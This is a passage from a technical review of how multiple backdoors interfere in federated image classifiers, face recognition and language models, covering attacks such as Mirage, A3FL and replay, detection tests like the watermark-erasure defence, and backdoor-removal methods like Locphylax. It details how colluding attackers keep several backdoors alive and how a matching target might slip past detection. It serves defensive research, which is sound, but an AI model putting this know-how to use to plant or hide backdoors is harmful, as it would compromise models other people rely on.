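Since $m$ can't be smaller than $b$, the worst attacker had at most 1.2% and the middle one at most 3.6%. The best had between 94.3% and 95.5%, so only one of the three backdoors worked.

Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to attackers competing for the same neurons. A backdoor depends on a path of neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, which pushes triggered inputs into the out-of-distribution region. When attackers use similar methods, such as relying on neurons that the clean task hardly needs, their paths overlap, and each backdoor requires different output values from the same neurons. The attacker who controls most of these neurons gets a working backdoor, and the others fail.

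The table shows a single winner less consistently than this account suggests. With Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10, the same arithmetic gives the middle attacker an ASR of at least 49%, so a second backdoor worked about half the time. With Chameleon on CIFAR-100, there was no winner, since even the best attacker had an ASR of only 33% to 42%.

The "dominant" attacker may also just be the most recent one. With three attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, about 27 of the 100 rounds would include an attacker, and about 25 of those would include only one. So the attackers mostly trained in turn, which is closer to planting backdoors sequentially than in parallel. In an illustration with two attackers, the successful backdoor changed between stages of training, as it would if each attacker undid the other's work. The winner's 95% shows that a plain attack can succeed in this set-up, but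 the paper has no runs with a lone plain attacker, so we can't say how well each of the three would have done alone.

### Backdoors inside the target class

Mirage was designed both as an attack and as a test of this explanation. If the backdoors conflict because they share the same out-of-distribution region, the conflict should disappear when each trigger instead moves images into the region of its own target class. The network already separates the classes, so backdoors with different targets would be separate too.

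In *Infighting in the Dark*, three attackers on CIFAR-100 had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 99.05%, and the supplement gives their individual rates as 99.5%, 99.0% and 98.7%. A lone attacker had an ASR of 99.8%. With five attackers, the lowest ASR on any of the three datasets was 97.5%. These small differences are probably noise, because the paper gives both 99.54% and 98.80% as the mean for three attackers on CIFAR-10.

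But A3FL did nearly as well, and its triggered images stay outside the target class. In the paper's plots, each attacker's images form a separate, tight group. Being out of distribution therefore does not by itself cause a conflict. Both successful methods keep triggered images with different targets apart.

Both methods also adapt the trigger to the model, while the four failing methods use fixed pictures, and this second difference weakens the test. According to the supplement, each attacker used the same picture in all four of those methods. The top four rows of the table therefore all test one set of triggers, which might be unusually easy to confuse or weak to begin with.

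An adapted trigger may also require only small changes to the weights. If a picture with the trigger already makes a clean network lean towards "airplane", training has little left to change, and small changes cause little conflict wherever the features lie. Li, Zhao and colleagues compare one version of Mirage, which trains its trigger for longer, with adversarial examples. They don't report how often their triggers produce the target on a clean network, a figure that would show how much of the 99% depends on a learned backdoor.

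### Is it the neurons or the features?

The evidence does not fully support the claim that attackers compete for neurons. The plots show that images with different triggers lie close together in feature space, and the attribution maps show that the network responds strongly only to the winning attacker's trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not identify which neurons each backdoor used or measure how many the backdoors shared.

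Their theoretical analysis splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. If two triggers produce similar features, the classifier can't distinguish them, so the output depends on which attacker dominates. This argument relies on overlapping features and doesn't depend on which neurons are involved either. In the linear example, such overlap produces opposed gradients in the final layer, so the two explanations are compatible there. In earlier layers, though, one can apply without the other. Two backdoors could use the same neurons in different combinations and remain easy to distinguish, or reach similar features through different neurons.

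One experiment in the supplement is weak evidence against the idea that backdoors compete for a particular set of neurons. Three attackers each used a different method (plain, Chameleon or Neurotoxin), and their backdoors still conflicted. Neurotoxin relies on weights that honest clients seldom change, whereas a plain attack changes any weights that reduce its loss. If the conflict arose because the attackers picked the same spare neurons, using different methods should have reduced it. However, the paper reports this result only as curves and doesn't measure how much the chosen weights differed.

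Another result suggests that even the fixed pictures can coexist. The paper also tested defences, including FoolsGold, in which the server gives less weight to updates that resemble one another. Under FoolsGold, the Neurotoxin attackers on CIFAR-10 had a mean ASR of 80.91% and a gap of 21.83 points, so the worst had at least 66%. With the same triggers, targets and network but without FoolsGold, the worst had less than 10%. FoolsGold made almost no difference on the other two datasets, so this may have been a lucky run, but it shows that a ResNet-18 can separate the three pictures.

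To test whether competition for neurons makes backdoors fail, an experimenter would first train each backdoor alone and find the neurons it needs. They would then train the backdoors together, with the same triggers, but restrict each backdoor to separate neurons. If the backdoors still failed, competition for neurons would not be the cause.

### Up to eight attackers in every round

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, independent attackers also had different targets, but most of their backdoors survived. The triggers were 24-pixel rectangles in the top left corner of the image, ranging from a horizontal line (1 by 24) through blocks to a vertical line (24 by 1). These triggers look at least as similar to one another as three different pictures do. On CIFAR-10, the mean ASR was 76.75% with eight attackers at once.

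The attackers in this test took part in every round and did not scale up their updates, so each averaged model contained a contribution from every backdoor. This is the parallel case of the gradient rule, in which opposed gradients slow learning but no backdoor has to survive a long stretch without training. Each attacker had its own data, and its update always counted for a tenth of the average, so there was no dilution. Adding attackers did reduce the number of honest clients. With eight attackers and ten places, attackers apparently supplied four-fifths of the updates.

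On CIFAR-10, the eight triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 85.9% when each was used alone, about nine points higher than when all eight were used together. Nearly all of the drop came from the vertical line, which had an ASR of only 27.2% in the group, while the other seven averaged 83.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the line's shape makes it hard to detect, but that can't be the main reason, because every trigger reached at least 74% alone.

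Interference is clearer in the Fashion-MNIST results (small grey pictures of clothes). When each of the eight triggers was the only one in the model, their success rates averaged 99.38%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the vertical line must have reached at least 95% alone. With all eight attackers present, it reached 41.3%. The tables don't show which other backdoor caused the drop or whether the triggered images received another attacker's target.

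Small changes in attack success rate (ASR) mean little in this study. In one table, the first trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 is 61.3% when it is the only trigger in the model, but elsewhere in the paper the lowest such result for any trigger is 74.1%. The mean ASR also rises from 61.3% with one attacker to 80.0% with seven, mainly because the first trigger happened to be weak and the later ones were stronger.

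On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the results were much closer to those in *Infighting in the Dark*. Two attackers had attack success rates (ASRs) of 89.3% and 86.3%. With a third, the ASRs were 89.9%, 4.5% and 1.9%, so one backdoor can exclude the others even when all the attackers train in every round. With eight attackers, though, no backdoor exceeded 0.05%, including the first attacker's, which wouldn't be expected if one backdoor always excluded the rest.

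### Opposed updates in federated averaging

In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) measured gradients directly. In their scenario, one adversary controls three clients and gives each a different trigger and target. In a first test on street signs, the triggers were white blocks in three corners of the image, and the clients attacked in different rounds. When a new backdoor began to work, an earlier one often failed.

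The cosines between the three clients' gradients were −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04, which correspond to angles of 96°, 100° and 93°. The gradients were therefore close to perpendicular, although Liu and colleagues call this a severe conflict. By the first-order rule, if the gradients have unit length, a step of 0.1 would raise another backdoor's loss by at most 0.017.

The measurement also covers only the network's final layer. Raising one class's probability there lowers the others, so backdoors with different targets partly oppose each other even if their triggers are unrelated. The rule requires both gradients to be taken at the same weights, but the clients attacked in different rounds, so their gradients seem to come from different versions of the model. When Liu and colleagues compared gradients from a single clean model, using three other kinds of trigger, the cosines lay between −0.06 and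 0.09.

As a remedy, each malicious client also trained on a few examples of the other two backdoors, a method called replay. With replay, a batch had 8 examples of the client's own backdoor, 3 of each of the other two and 50 clean ones. Without it, a batch had 14 examples of the client's own backdoor and 50 clean ones, so the amount of poison was the same. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

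| Dataset | Replay | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 7.30 | 99.98 | 3.58 | 69.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 96.91 | 94.49 | 99.28 | 73.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0 | 99.96 | 0 | 45.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 91.19 | 95.80 | 92.25 | 52.63 |
| GTSRB | No | 0 | 99.96 | 0 | 94.70 |
| GTSRB | Yes | 98.72 | 99.83 | 99.30 | 98.13 |

Without replay, only one of the three backdoors worked, and Liu and colleagues say it was the most recent. With replay, all three worked, and the cosine similarities between the clients' gradients became positive. Liu and colleagues conclude that replay preserved the backdoors by removing the conflict between updates.

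A simpler explanation is that with replay, every client trains all three backdoors, so the last client to attack also retrains the other two. The earlier backdoors would then survive even if the angle between updates had no effect. The cosine similarities between updates would become positive anyway, because the clients train on similar mixtures of data.

Another problem is that the malicious clients scaled up their updates so that the averaged model would move most of the way to the attacker's own model. After such a round, an earlier backdoor survives mainly if it survived that client's local training. The damage then happens on the client, before the server averages the updates, so the cosine between two uploaded updates is a poor measure of it. The lower clean accuracy without replay is also consistent with updates large enough to disturb the rest of the network.

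Closer gradients also did not reliably go with higher ASRs. The paper's own triggers had larger positive gradient cosines than white triangles placed at different positions, but with replay, the triangles reached a mean ASR of 99.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% for the paper's triggers. This comparison may be unreliable because the paper prints the same CIFAR-100 results for two different triggers, so at least one entry in its tables is wrong.

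One result suggests that a failed backdoor may still be present in the weights. In the CIFAR-10 run without replay, the third client's ASR rose from 3.6% when the attack stopped to 38.9% thirty rounds later. If no client was still training that backdoor, the network can't have lost it completely; the later backdoor must have suppressed it, and ordinary training then partly undid the suppression.

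### Ten backdoors in one weight matrix

Sharing weights does not necessarily cause a conflict. The ten face-recognition backdoors in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* all change the same final layer, yet each stayed within about one point of the ASR it had alone.

The system checks whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers and accepts the pair as a match if the angle between the vectors is small enough. The vectors for one person's photographs point in nearly the same direction, so they form a narrow cone. Each backdoor makes the system fail to recognise one chosen person. Its ASR is the share of pairs of that person's photographs that the system classifies as showing two different people.

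Each backdoor removes from the feature space the one direction that the chosen person's photographs share. Only the small differences between the photographs remain. These point in all directions, so the angle between two photographs of that person becomes large.

The removal hardly affects anyone else, because the cones of different people are nearly perpendicular. If $x$ is the removed direction and $v$ is a unit vector for another person, the squared length of what remains of $v$ is

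$$1-(x\cdot v)^2.$$

For two random unit vectors $x$ and $v$ in $d$ dimensions, the average of $(x\cdot v)^2$ is $1/d$. With 512 dimensions, one backdoor removes about 0.2% of the squared length of another person's vector, and ten remove about 2%. If two people's vectors had a cosine of 0.5, hiding one person would remove 25% of the other's squared length. So the result depends on the network already separating the faces well.

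The planting method also limits interference. Each later edit removes another direction and can't restore one that an earlier edit removed, so a later backdoor can make an earlier one slightly less precise but can't reverse it. A training step could reverse it, because it can raise a weight that an earlier step lowered.

These ten backdoors also have the same output, "different people", so their targets never conflict. The paper separately tested the opposite output, with four backdoors that each made the system accept photographs of two particular people as one person. Their ASRs were 98.1% to 98.5% alone and 97.9% to 99.1% together. No model combined the two kinds, for example by hiding a person whom another backdoor was supposed to match with someone else.

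Two backdoors can change the same weights without conflict if they change them in perpendicular directions. The number of weights they share is therefore a poor guide to interference unless we also know what changes each backdoor requires in those weights.

### Why clean accuracy can stay high

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied whether a backdoor's gradients are perpendicular to those of the clean task, across 14 attacks and 12 defences. They did not measure the angle between two backdoors, so their findings don't show that several backdoors can coexist.

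They start from the observation that a network often learns a backdoor within about ten epochs, long before it has finished learning the clean task. They therefore treat training as two stages, with weights $\theta_b$ after the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ after the clean stage. For a triggered input $x_b$, a linear approximation of the network gives

$$f(x_b,\theta_c)\approx f(x_b,\theta_b)+\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

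If the gradient is perpendicular to the later change in the weights, the last term is zero and the output for the triggered input stays the same. This is the first-order rule applied to the network's output instead of its loss. It explains how a backdoor can survive a long period of clean training, as long as the linear approximation holds.

The measured angles were only roughly 90°. For the BadNets checkerboard on CIFAR-10, the angle was 72° after 10 epochs and 79° after 100. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70° as orthogonal for a deep network, although the cosine of 70° is 0.34. With the same 20° tolerance, the "severe" conflict in *Act in Collusion* would also count as orthogonal.

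They also argue that the separation is weaker for backdoors that affect only one source class. Such a backdoor has to detect the class as well as the trigger, so it uses some of the same features as the clean task. Two backdoors with the same source class would also share those features with each other, but their gradients could still either agree or conflict.

Two backdoors' gradients can both be perpendicular to the clean task's gradient and still point in opposite directions. For example, the clean gradient might point up, one backdoor's gradient east and the other's west. A step on either backdoor would then undo the other's progress while leaving the clean loss unchanged, to first order. This would explain why backdoors can destroy one another with little effect on ordinary images. In the CIFAR-100 experiments in *Infighting in the Dark*, two of the three backdoors failed with the plain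 attacks and clean accuracy was 69.4%, while all three worked with Mirage and clean accuracy was 71.7%.

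## When one backdoor is planted after another

When a second backdoor goes into a model without the first one's triggered examples, the first can weaken through overwriting or through ordinary forgetting.

### Overwriting and forgetting

Let $A_0$ be the first backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) before the further training. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be its ASR after further training on clean data, and $A_{\text{second}}$ its ASR after equally long training that also plants a second backdoor. The total loss then has two parts:

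$$A_0-A_{\text{second}}=\underbrace{A_0-A_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{second}}}_{\text{overwriting}}$$

Suppose the first backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) starts at 98%. If it falls to 85% after further training on clean data, but to 30% after training that plants the second backdoor, then forgetting accounts for 13 points of the 68-point drop and overwriting for the other 55.

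In *Coward*'s experiment with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, planting a second backdoor weakened the first clearly more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The first backdoor used WaNet as its trigger and class 1 as its target, and the second used a pixel pattern and class 0.

The experiment tested one pair of triggers in one order, so we don't know whether the pixel pattern would have been weakened as much if it had been planted first. The control was ordinary fine-tuning, which mostly repeats what the network has already learned. Planting a backdoor teaches it something new, which probably changes the weights more. Training the network on a harmless new task would show whether any new learning does this much damage.

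The measured amount of forgetting also depends on batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use to rescale each activation with a running mean and variance collected during training. Fine-tuning on different images changes these statistics, so an old triggered image can produce different activations even if the weights have hardly changed. In the WaNet experiment, researchers stored the statistics of each stage and switched between them.

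A follow-up experiment in the supplement to *Coward* tested the effect of this switching on a watermark planted in pictures of handwritten digits. With the switching, the watermark survived ordinary fine-tuning clearly better than it survived a new backdoor. Without it, the two kinds of training did about the same damage, so an experimenter who ignored these statistics could conclude that overwriting doesn't exist.

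### Why a shared target can preserve the first backdoor

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) relies on the opposite effect, in which a later backdoor preserves an earlier one that has the same target. *Coward* explains both effects with the out-of-distribution region, which clean training rarely touches but where the second backdoor's triggered images land. If the second backdoor has the same target, it teaches the network to give this region the label the first one needs. If the target is different, the network relabels the region and the first backdoor stops working.

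When backdoors are planted in parallel, sharing a target also helps, but backdoors with different targets often coexist. The explanation can account for this if the region can be divided. When the training data contains examples of both backdoors, the network can learn the boundary between their parts of the region. In sequential planting, no examples of the first trigger remain to mark that boundary, so the second target can spread over the whole region.

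If this explanation is right, the first trigger should start to produce the second backdoor's target. The falling ASR in the WaNet experiment can't confirm this, because ASR would fall equally if the network began to classify the warped images correctly. A federated model in the same paper provides better evidence. The server had planted a watermark in unrelated images, with class 8 as its target, and a malicious client then added a backdoor with class 0 as its target. The client's model classified the watermarked images as class 0, along with unrelated images that had no trigger. This is the cross-activation the explanation predicts, on a large scale, but the paper shows it for only one client, chosen as an illustration.

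The explanation also implies that it should hardly matter whether the two triggers look alike. *Coward* tested six watermark triggers, including a diagonal pattern, noise and WaNet, with three kinds of attacker's trigger, and the attack suppressed the watermark in nearly every malicious model regardless of the combination. In the linear example, however, unrelated triggers don't interfere at all. Both results can hold if most triggers share a large component in feature space that marks an input as unusual. The language-model measurements by Iwahana and colleagues also suggest this.

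One of the attacker's three triggers fits this explanation less well. It was a natural feature of the photographs, and there is no obvious reason for photographs with that feature to lie outside the region that ordinary images occupy. It still suppressed the watermark about as reliably as the artificial triggers did. Perhaps mislabeling any group of images is enough to disturb a weakly learned rule.

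The contrast between the two effects also comes from separate studies. In the WaNet experiment, the two backdoors never had the same target. A much more direct test would be to plant the same two triggers in the same order and change only the second target.

### Two detection tests that read opposite signals

Defenses in federated learning use both effects to find malicious clients. The server can't see the clients' data, but it can plant a rule in the global model, send the model out and check whether each returned copy still follows the rule. Since the server has no images from the clients' task, it uses unrelated ones, such as handwritten characters when the clients classify photographs.

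In the test by Li and Dai, which I will be calling the preservation test, the server gives these images random labels.

An honest client's training should gradually erase such arbitrary labels, but a malicious client's backdoor should preserve them for its target class. If a returned model still gives the planted label to more than 95% of the images assigned to any one class, the server treats the client as malicious.

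*Coward* tests whether a client's training erases a watermark. To make the watermark, the server takes 1,000 unrelated images, gives each class a fixed label, and adds a trigger (WaNet by default) to a fifth of the images, with class 8 as the target. An honest client's training should leave most of the watermark intact, while a backdoor with a different target should destroy it. The server excludes a client if its model still assigns fewer than 5% of the watermarked images to class 8.

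A high score therefore counts against a client in the preservation test but in its favour in the erasure test. Networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence, even if nobody has planted anything. In the preservation test, this can make an honest client look as if it had preserved a planted label. In the erasure test, a bias towards class 8 only raises an honest client's score, which helps to clear it. A bias towards another class could still cause a false alarm, but only if the score fell below 5%. In the paper's examples, class 8 usually remained the most common prediction for images with the watermark trigger, even when predictions for images without it had drifted to other classes.

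The table gives results from *Coward* for one attacker among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious updates the test catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest updates it rejects. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Differences between clients' data | Preservation, TPR | Preservation, FPR | Erasure, TPR | Erasure, FPR |
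|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | 97.5 | 23.0 | 99.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 93.0 | 31.0 | 99.0 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mild | 95.0 | 47.0 | 98.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strong | 76.0 | 43.6 | 98.0 | 8.6 |
| EMNIST (characters) | Mild | 99.0 | 57.8 | 98.0 | 1.6 |
| EMNIST (characters) | Strong | 96.0 | 45.6 | 98.0 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. With nine honest clients in a round, the server discards about two honest updates per round at an FPR of 23.0%, and about one every three rounds at 3.9%. The preservation test results here come from a competitor's runs. Li and Dai report that the test consistently outperformed earlier defences across a wide range of settings.

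The detection rates are also evidence about interference, since a client is caught when its training pushes the watermark below 5%. The most convincing evidence comes from a smaller run in which the same ten clients took part in every round. One client behaved honestly for 20 rounds and then began its attack. The watermark in its model dropped to almost zero, while it stayed high in the other nine. The attacker's honest rounds serve as a control because its data had not otherwise changed.

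But the server trains the watermark for only five iterations, at a low learning rate, on images unrelated to the task. Its rapid disappearance doesn't show that a thoroughly trained backdoor would vanish as quickly.

If the shared-region explanation is right, the erasure test will miss an attacker whose target is the watermark's own class. The paper varied the watermark's target over classes 1 to 9 with the attacker's target fixed at 0, and the TPR was at least 98.5% each time. It did not test class 0, where the two targets would match. A test with independent attackers may show the problem. The TPR was 98.7% when they made up 30% of the clients but 86.2% at 70%, although the paper's text gives more than 99% throughout. If one of seven attackers had class 8 as its target and escaped every time, the TPR would be about $6/7$, or 85.7%. This is a guess, and checking it would require the TPR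 for each attacker.

### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

*Backdoor Collapse* uses interference between backdoors to repair a language model that may contain an unknown one. In its method, Locphylax, the defender first plants two backdoors with known triggers and the same harmless output, "What can I say". The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

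The main experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The unknown backdoor made the model put "Aha" before its answer. Its trigger was the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare. The table shows the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Model | Trigger | Before | After plain fine-tuning | After Locphylax |
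|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Passage | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Phrase | 96.6 | 22.8 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Word | 90.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Passage | 94.5 | 92.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Phrase | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word | 88.4 | 78.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Passage | 100.0 | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Phrase | 100.0 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Word | 98.0 | 86.0 | 8.3 |

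The last column averages 4.41%, the figure in the paper's abstract, compared with about 74% after plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed close to its original level. Forgetting explains nearly the whole effect for the word trigger on Mistral, where plain fine-tuning had already reduced the ASR to 1.6%, but it explains very little on Llama and Qwen.

Plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though. Fine-Mixing, another method in the comparison, cut the average ASR to about 19% without planting any backdoors. It blends the model's weights with those of the clean original and then fine-tunes the result, so unlike Locphylax, it needs access to those clean weights.

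The method also worked on backdoors planted by editing weights or by corrupting the human feedback used in training, leaving ASR between 0% and 8.25%. It was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time afterwards.

### Do shared outputs explain the clustering?

*Backdoor Collapse* attributes its success to "backdoor aggregation", meaning that old and new backdoors gather in the same part of the final layer. Part of this gathering is built into the method. During planting, an extra loss pulls together the final-layer activations of inputs with the two known triggers. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average activations for the two triggers, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average squared distances of the individual inputs from their own trigger's average. The paper's formula then simplifies to

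$$L_{\text{cluster}}=2(V_1+V_2)+2\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2.$$

This loss is zero only when all these inputs have identical activations, so if the model was trained with it, the two known triggers should be close together. The unknown trigger does not appear in the formula, so only its closeness to the other two is informative.

The activations may still occupy that position because the outputs are the same. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final activations $h$ with a vector $u_v$ for each token $v$. The score of token $v$ is $u_v\cdot h$, leaving out normalisation. If two prompts both make the model begin with "What", then $u_{\text{What}}\cdot h$ exceeds the score of every other token for both prompts. This alone pushes the two sets of activations towards the same part of the space, regardless of how the model recognised the triggers.

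The paper gives a similar explanation, that the new backdoors overwrite the old one's answer, so the triggers end up with similar responses and activations. In its three worked examples, one for each way of planting the unknown backdoor, the old trigger produced "What can I say?" after the new backdoors were planted. These examples can't support the paper's further claim that the triggers converge regardless of their outputs, because the outputs had become the same.

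The plots also fit the simpler explanation, since the triggers' activations come together only in the last layer, just before the model chooses its output. A useful check would be to examine only the inputs for which the old trigger still produced "Aha". If their activations were also close to those of the new triggers, shared outputs could not explain the similarity.

Shared outputs don't explain why the old trigger began to produce the new answer. Nobody had trained the model to answer "What can I say" after "Current year 2024". The new training must have taught it a rule broad enough to include the old trigger. That rule might also include odd phrases that nobody has planted as triggers, and testing the model with one would show whether it does.

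Experiments on attention heads give better evidence that the backdoors share something before the last layer. The experimenters disabled a head's selectivity by making it attend evenly to all earlier tokens, then measured how far ASR fell. In the Qwen model, the old trigger depended most on layer 18 before the new backdoors were planted. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, as the new triggers did. In a second model, the effect of disabling a head in layer 7 rose from 19% to 96%, while the effect in layer 5 fell from 97% to 22%. The old trigger seems to have switched to a route that the new backdoors use, which is more than a similarity in the final activations.

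Disabling a single head in Qwen's layer 4 reduced the old trigger's ASR by 94% on average, but reduced the new triggers' ASRs by only about 50%. If the old trigger only uses the new route, its link to the new answer may be weak enough for a small disturbance to break.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* examines the repair step on its own, without a clustering loss or a common output. The eight backdoors fell into four classes of behaviour:

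| Class | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Language | French; German |
| Sentiment | A positive situation; a negative situation |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | All capitals; all lower case |

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, the experimenters placed its trigger in 1% of the training texts and kept each text's normal continuation. They ran this training for 20 steps, one backdoor at a time, and tested all eight afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the attack success rates unchanged, so forgetting can't explain the losses in that model.

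In that model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as their similar behaviour would suggest. But removing either letter-case backdoor suppressed the French one too, and the language and letter-case classes affected each other. The fixed-sentence backdoors kept ASRs close to 100% on average when other classes were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

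Similar behaviour therefore didn't reliably predict whether removing one backdoor would remove another. "Bob" and "Alice" have almost the same output, yet in both Gaperon models the ASR of "Bob" stayed constant when any other backdoor was removed, including "Alice". A change of language and a change of case are less obviously similar, but both alter the form of a continuation without prescribing its content. The model may use some of the same mechanisms for both, though the study doesn't test this.

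The study proposes a different predictor, which compares the changes that two removals cause inside the model. Take inputs that carry trigger $b$, and let $d_r^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the activations of component $\ell$ after the removal of backdoor $r$. The components are the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them. The distance between the removal of $r$ and the removal of $b$ itself is

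$$\text{CASD}_{r,b}=\sum_{\ell}\big|d_r^{(\ell)}-d_b^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

A small distance means that removing $r$ changed the model's response to trigger $b$ about as much, component by component, as removing $b$ did. Smaller distances went with lower ASRs, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 for Gaperon (1 means that both quantities put all cases in the same order). ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply.

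The distance may mostly reflect that the French backdoor has stopped working, rather than predict it. If removing another backdoor happens to stop the French one, the model continues in English after the French trigger, just as it does when the French backdoor is removed directly. The activations on those inputs should then change in similar ways. A prediction would have to use measurements from before the removal, such as the similarity of the two triggers' effects in the original model.

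The measure also records only the size of each change, so two removals could get the same value while moving the activations in different directions. The correlation depends on how the experimenters measured the changes. For the larger Qwen model, it fell from 0.90 to 0.73 when they used ordinary distance instead of the angle between activations.

The transfer between two backdoors also depends on how strongly one is removed, so it is not a fixed property of the pair. Other backdoors weakened more when more of the training texts contained the trigger and when the learning rate was higher. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed from the control's, so the removals had not simply damaged the model.

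The experimenters replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis to test whether the transfer depended on the triggers' similar format. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, while removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. The similar format therefore can't fully explain the transfer, but one pair of backdoors is too little evidence to tell how much it contributes.

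The Gaperon models learned the French and German backdoors during their original training, and the experimenters added the other six later. Both old backdoors still worked afterwards, so a later backdoor with a different target doesn't always overwrite an earlier one. The later training lasted only 50 steps, and each new backdoor appeared in 1% of the texts. In *Backdoor Collapse*, by contrast, the new backdoors shared one output and training actively pulled their activations together, which may be why they took over the old trigger.

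*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that developers could plant their own backdoors during training and remove them later to protect against any that an attacker had added. The proposal relies on the removal carrying over to the attacker's backdoors, not on the planted backdoors overwriting them. Based on the study's evidence, this would have worked against some of the language and letter-case backdoors, but not against those that use a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

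## How many backdoors a model can hold

The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* held eight backdoors at once, but some image classifiers in federated learning could not hold three. One possible explanation is that the model runs out of capacity. How plausible this is depends on how much capacity a model has and how much a backdoor needs.

### Storage, training and clean accuracy

"Capacity" can refer to three different limits. The highest is the amount of information the weights could store. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates this by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters can therefore store at most 128 billion bits, however it is trained.

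Training uses only part of this storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount the models memorised levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, an increase of only 9% for twice the storage.

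The third limit is how many rules a model can hold without harming clean accuracy. This is the limit that matters for backdoors, so capacity here means the number of distinct trigger-target rules a model can hold at a stated ASR and clean accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a network's weights might be able to encode 10,000 rules, training might fit 3,000, and clean accuracy might start to fall after 500. If clean accuracy must stay unchanged, the capacity is 500.

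### Excess capacity

A network can hold a backdoor only if it has some freedom left over from its intended task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from, $h^*$ the classifier that gives the true labels, and $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$. The learner can memorise $k$ "irrelevant sets" on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

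$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. For backdoors, $X_i$ contains the inputs that carry trigger $i$, and $b_i$ is its target. The second condition allows no loss of clean accuracy. The requirement "for every choice of labels" is also strict, because the classifier must be able to give any two triggers different targets.

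*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates two results about memorization capacity. If the capacity is zero for the triggers available to an attacker, no backdoor attack can succeed under the theory's conditions. If it is at least $k$, an attacker can carry out $k$ attacks at once, each with a different trigger.

A linear classifier shows where the spare capacity comes from. Suppose it has 512 features, but clean photographs vary in only 100 dimensions and have no component in the other 412. Each of 412 triggers can then add a vector of length 1 in its own unused direction. If every clean photograph scores between $-3$ and $3$, a weight of $+4$ or $-4$ along a trigger's direction forces the label and leaves the scores of clean photographs unchanged. This classifier can hold at least 412 backdoors with any mixture of the two targets, but no more than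 512, because a linear classifier without a constant term can't produce every possible labelling of more than $d$ points in $d$ dimensions.

The theory assumes only two classes, each making up at least 2% of the inputs. It also assumes that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all ordinary inputs correctly, that a trigger never changes an input's true label, and that the learner always picks a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training data. This last assumption rules out any gap between what the weights could hold and what training finds, so the theory doesn't show whether gradient descent would learn all 412 backdoors.

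In Manoj and Blum's theorem for classifiers of this kind, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how complex the set of classifiers is, not on the amount of clean data. The poisoning rate can therefore shrink towards zero as the clean data grows. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough at every model size, although their language models are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions.

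Another theorem limits the length of the weight vector. No sufficiently short weight vector fits both the clean and the poisoned data if there are enough poisoned examples and the trigger is no longer than the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the decision boundary. Capacity therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of weights.

### A count for random rules

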